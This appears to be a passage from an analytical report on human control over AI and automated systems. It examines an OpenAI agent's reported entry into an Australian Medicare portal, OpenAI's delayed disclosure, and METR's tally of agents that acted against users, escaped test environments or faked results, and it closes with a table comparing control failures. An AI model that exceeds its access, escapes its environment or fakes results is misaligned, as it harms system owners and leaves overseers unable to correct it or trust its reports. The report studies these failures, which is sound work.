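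The 29-day delay that followed was OpenAI's choice and had nothing to do with speed. The company had the evidence and could have called the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give them a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The wish to be complete is understandable, but the people with authority over the website could not decide what to do about a hole they had not heard of. When OpenAI did write, it used an address meant for tips from the public, which the minister Katy Gallagher says also attracts hoaxes. It had better contacts, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, that same month.

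Services Australia handled the email much like any other report of a flaw and rated the incident as low impact. Given what it knew, that was defensible. The files were mostly dull, and if the agency alerted the prime minister to every flaw in a statistics page, he would soon stop paying attention. But the rating was based only on which files were taken, and didn't account for the fact that an AI agent had taken them. Albanese's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The country's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after an aide to Gallagher sent a text message asking whether anyone had told it.

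Evidence was the first condition to fail for the Australian government, which could not challenge or stop anything without it. Once its staff had confirmed the flaw, they switched the site off within the day. The conditions also failed in two organisations at once, a situation that none of the lists of requirements for control really covers. OpenAI had authority over the agent, and for at least 29 days it had knowledge that Australia, which had authority over the website, needed in order to act.

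### Cases chosen because something went wrong

All four main cases became known because they went badly, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose organisations receive 1,000 warnings a year like the one at OpenAI on 27 June, and act in time on all but ten. The public hears about those ten. It would hear about the same number if organisations received only 20 warnings and missed ten, so nobody could tell from the reports whether organisations missed 1% of warnings or half of them. Famous successes such as Petrov's have the opposite defect, because people remember them for being extraordinary.

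Longer lists of incidents don't establish a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable runs passed without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so what happened in July was not unique. The UN panel says in its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel gives no probability of a severe loss of control. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, which would begin to supply the missing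 numbers.

The accounts also come largely from people with a stake in how the events are described. The Israeli army has reasons to deny careless targeting, and anonymous officers may want to shift the blame upwards. OpenAI wrote the only full timeline of its own response and, as The Straits Times notes, has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. In the Medicare case, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Even METR, which took no payment, accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits and let OpenAI remove non-public information. METR says it noted any removal that hid something important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators again.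 The evidence on Robodebt is stronger, because a royal commission can compel witnesses and documents.

The table shows how the cases fare against the three conditions and includes Hugging Face's defence for comparison. The Lavender entries assume that the officers' account is true.

| Case | Assessing the evidence | Challenging the options | Enforcing an alternative | When control failed | Evaluability or speed |
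|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Failed for the officers who approved targets | Unclear | Officers could refuse a target | Late 2023, when officers no longer had to check the intelligence | Volume, at a pace that commanders chose |
| Robodebt | Lawyers and some staff saw the flaw; the Cabinet did not get the advice | Failed | Ministers could stop the scheme at any time | 2015, before the first notices | Neither |
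| OpenAI's agents | Staff saw the signs, but those in charge missed their meaning | No sign that the warning in May reached those in charge | Worked on 20 July, after a first repair had failed | Late May to early July 2026 | Mostly neither; speed mattered once the attack began |
| Medicare portal, for Australia | Failed until OpenAI's email | Impossible without evidence | Worked within a day of confirming the flaw | 19 June 2026 | Speed and volume for up to 54 days, then neither |
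| Hugging Face's defence | Enough to recognise an intruder | Little need for it | Worked within two days, after some loss of data | Control largely held | Fast attack, but the company could act before it understood |
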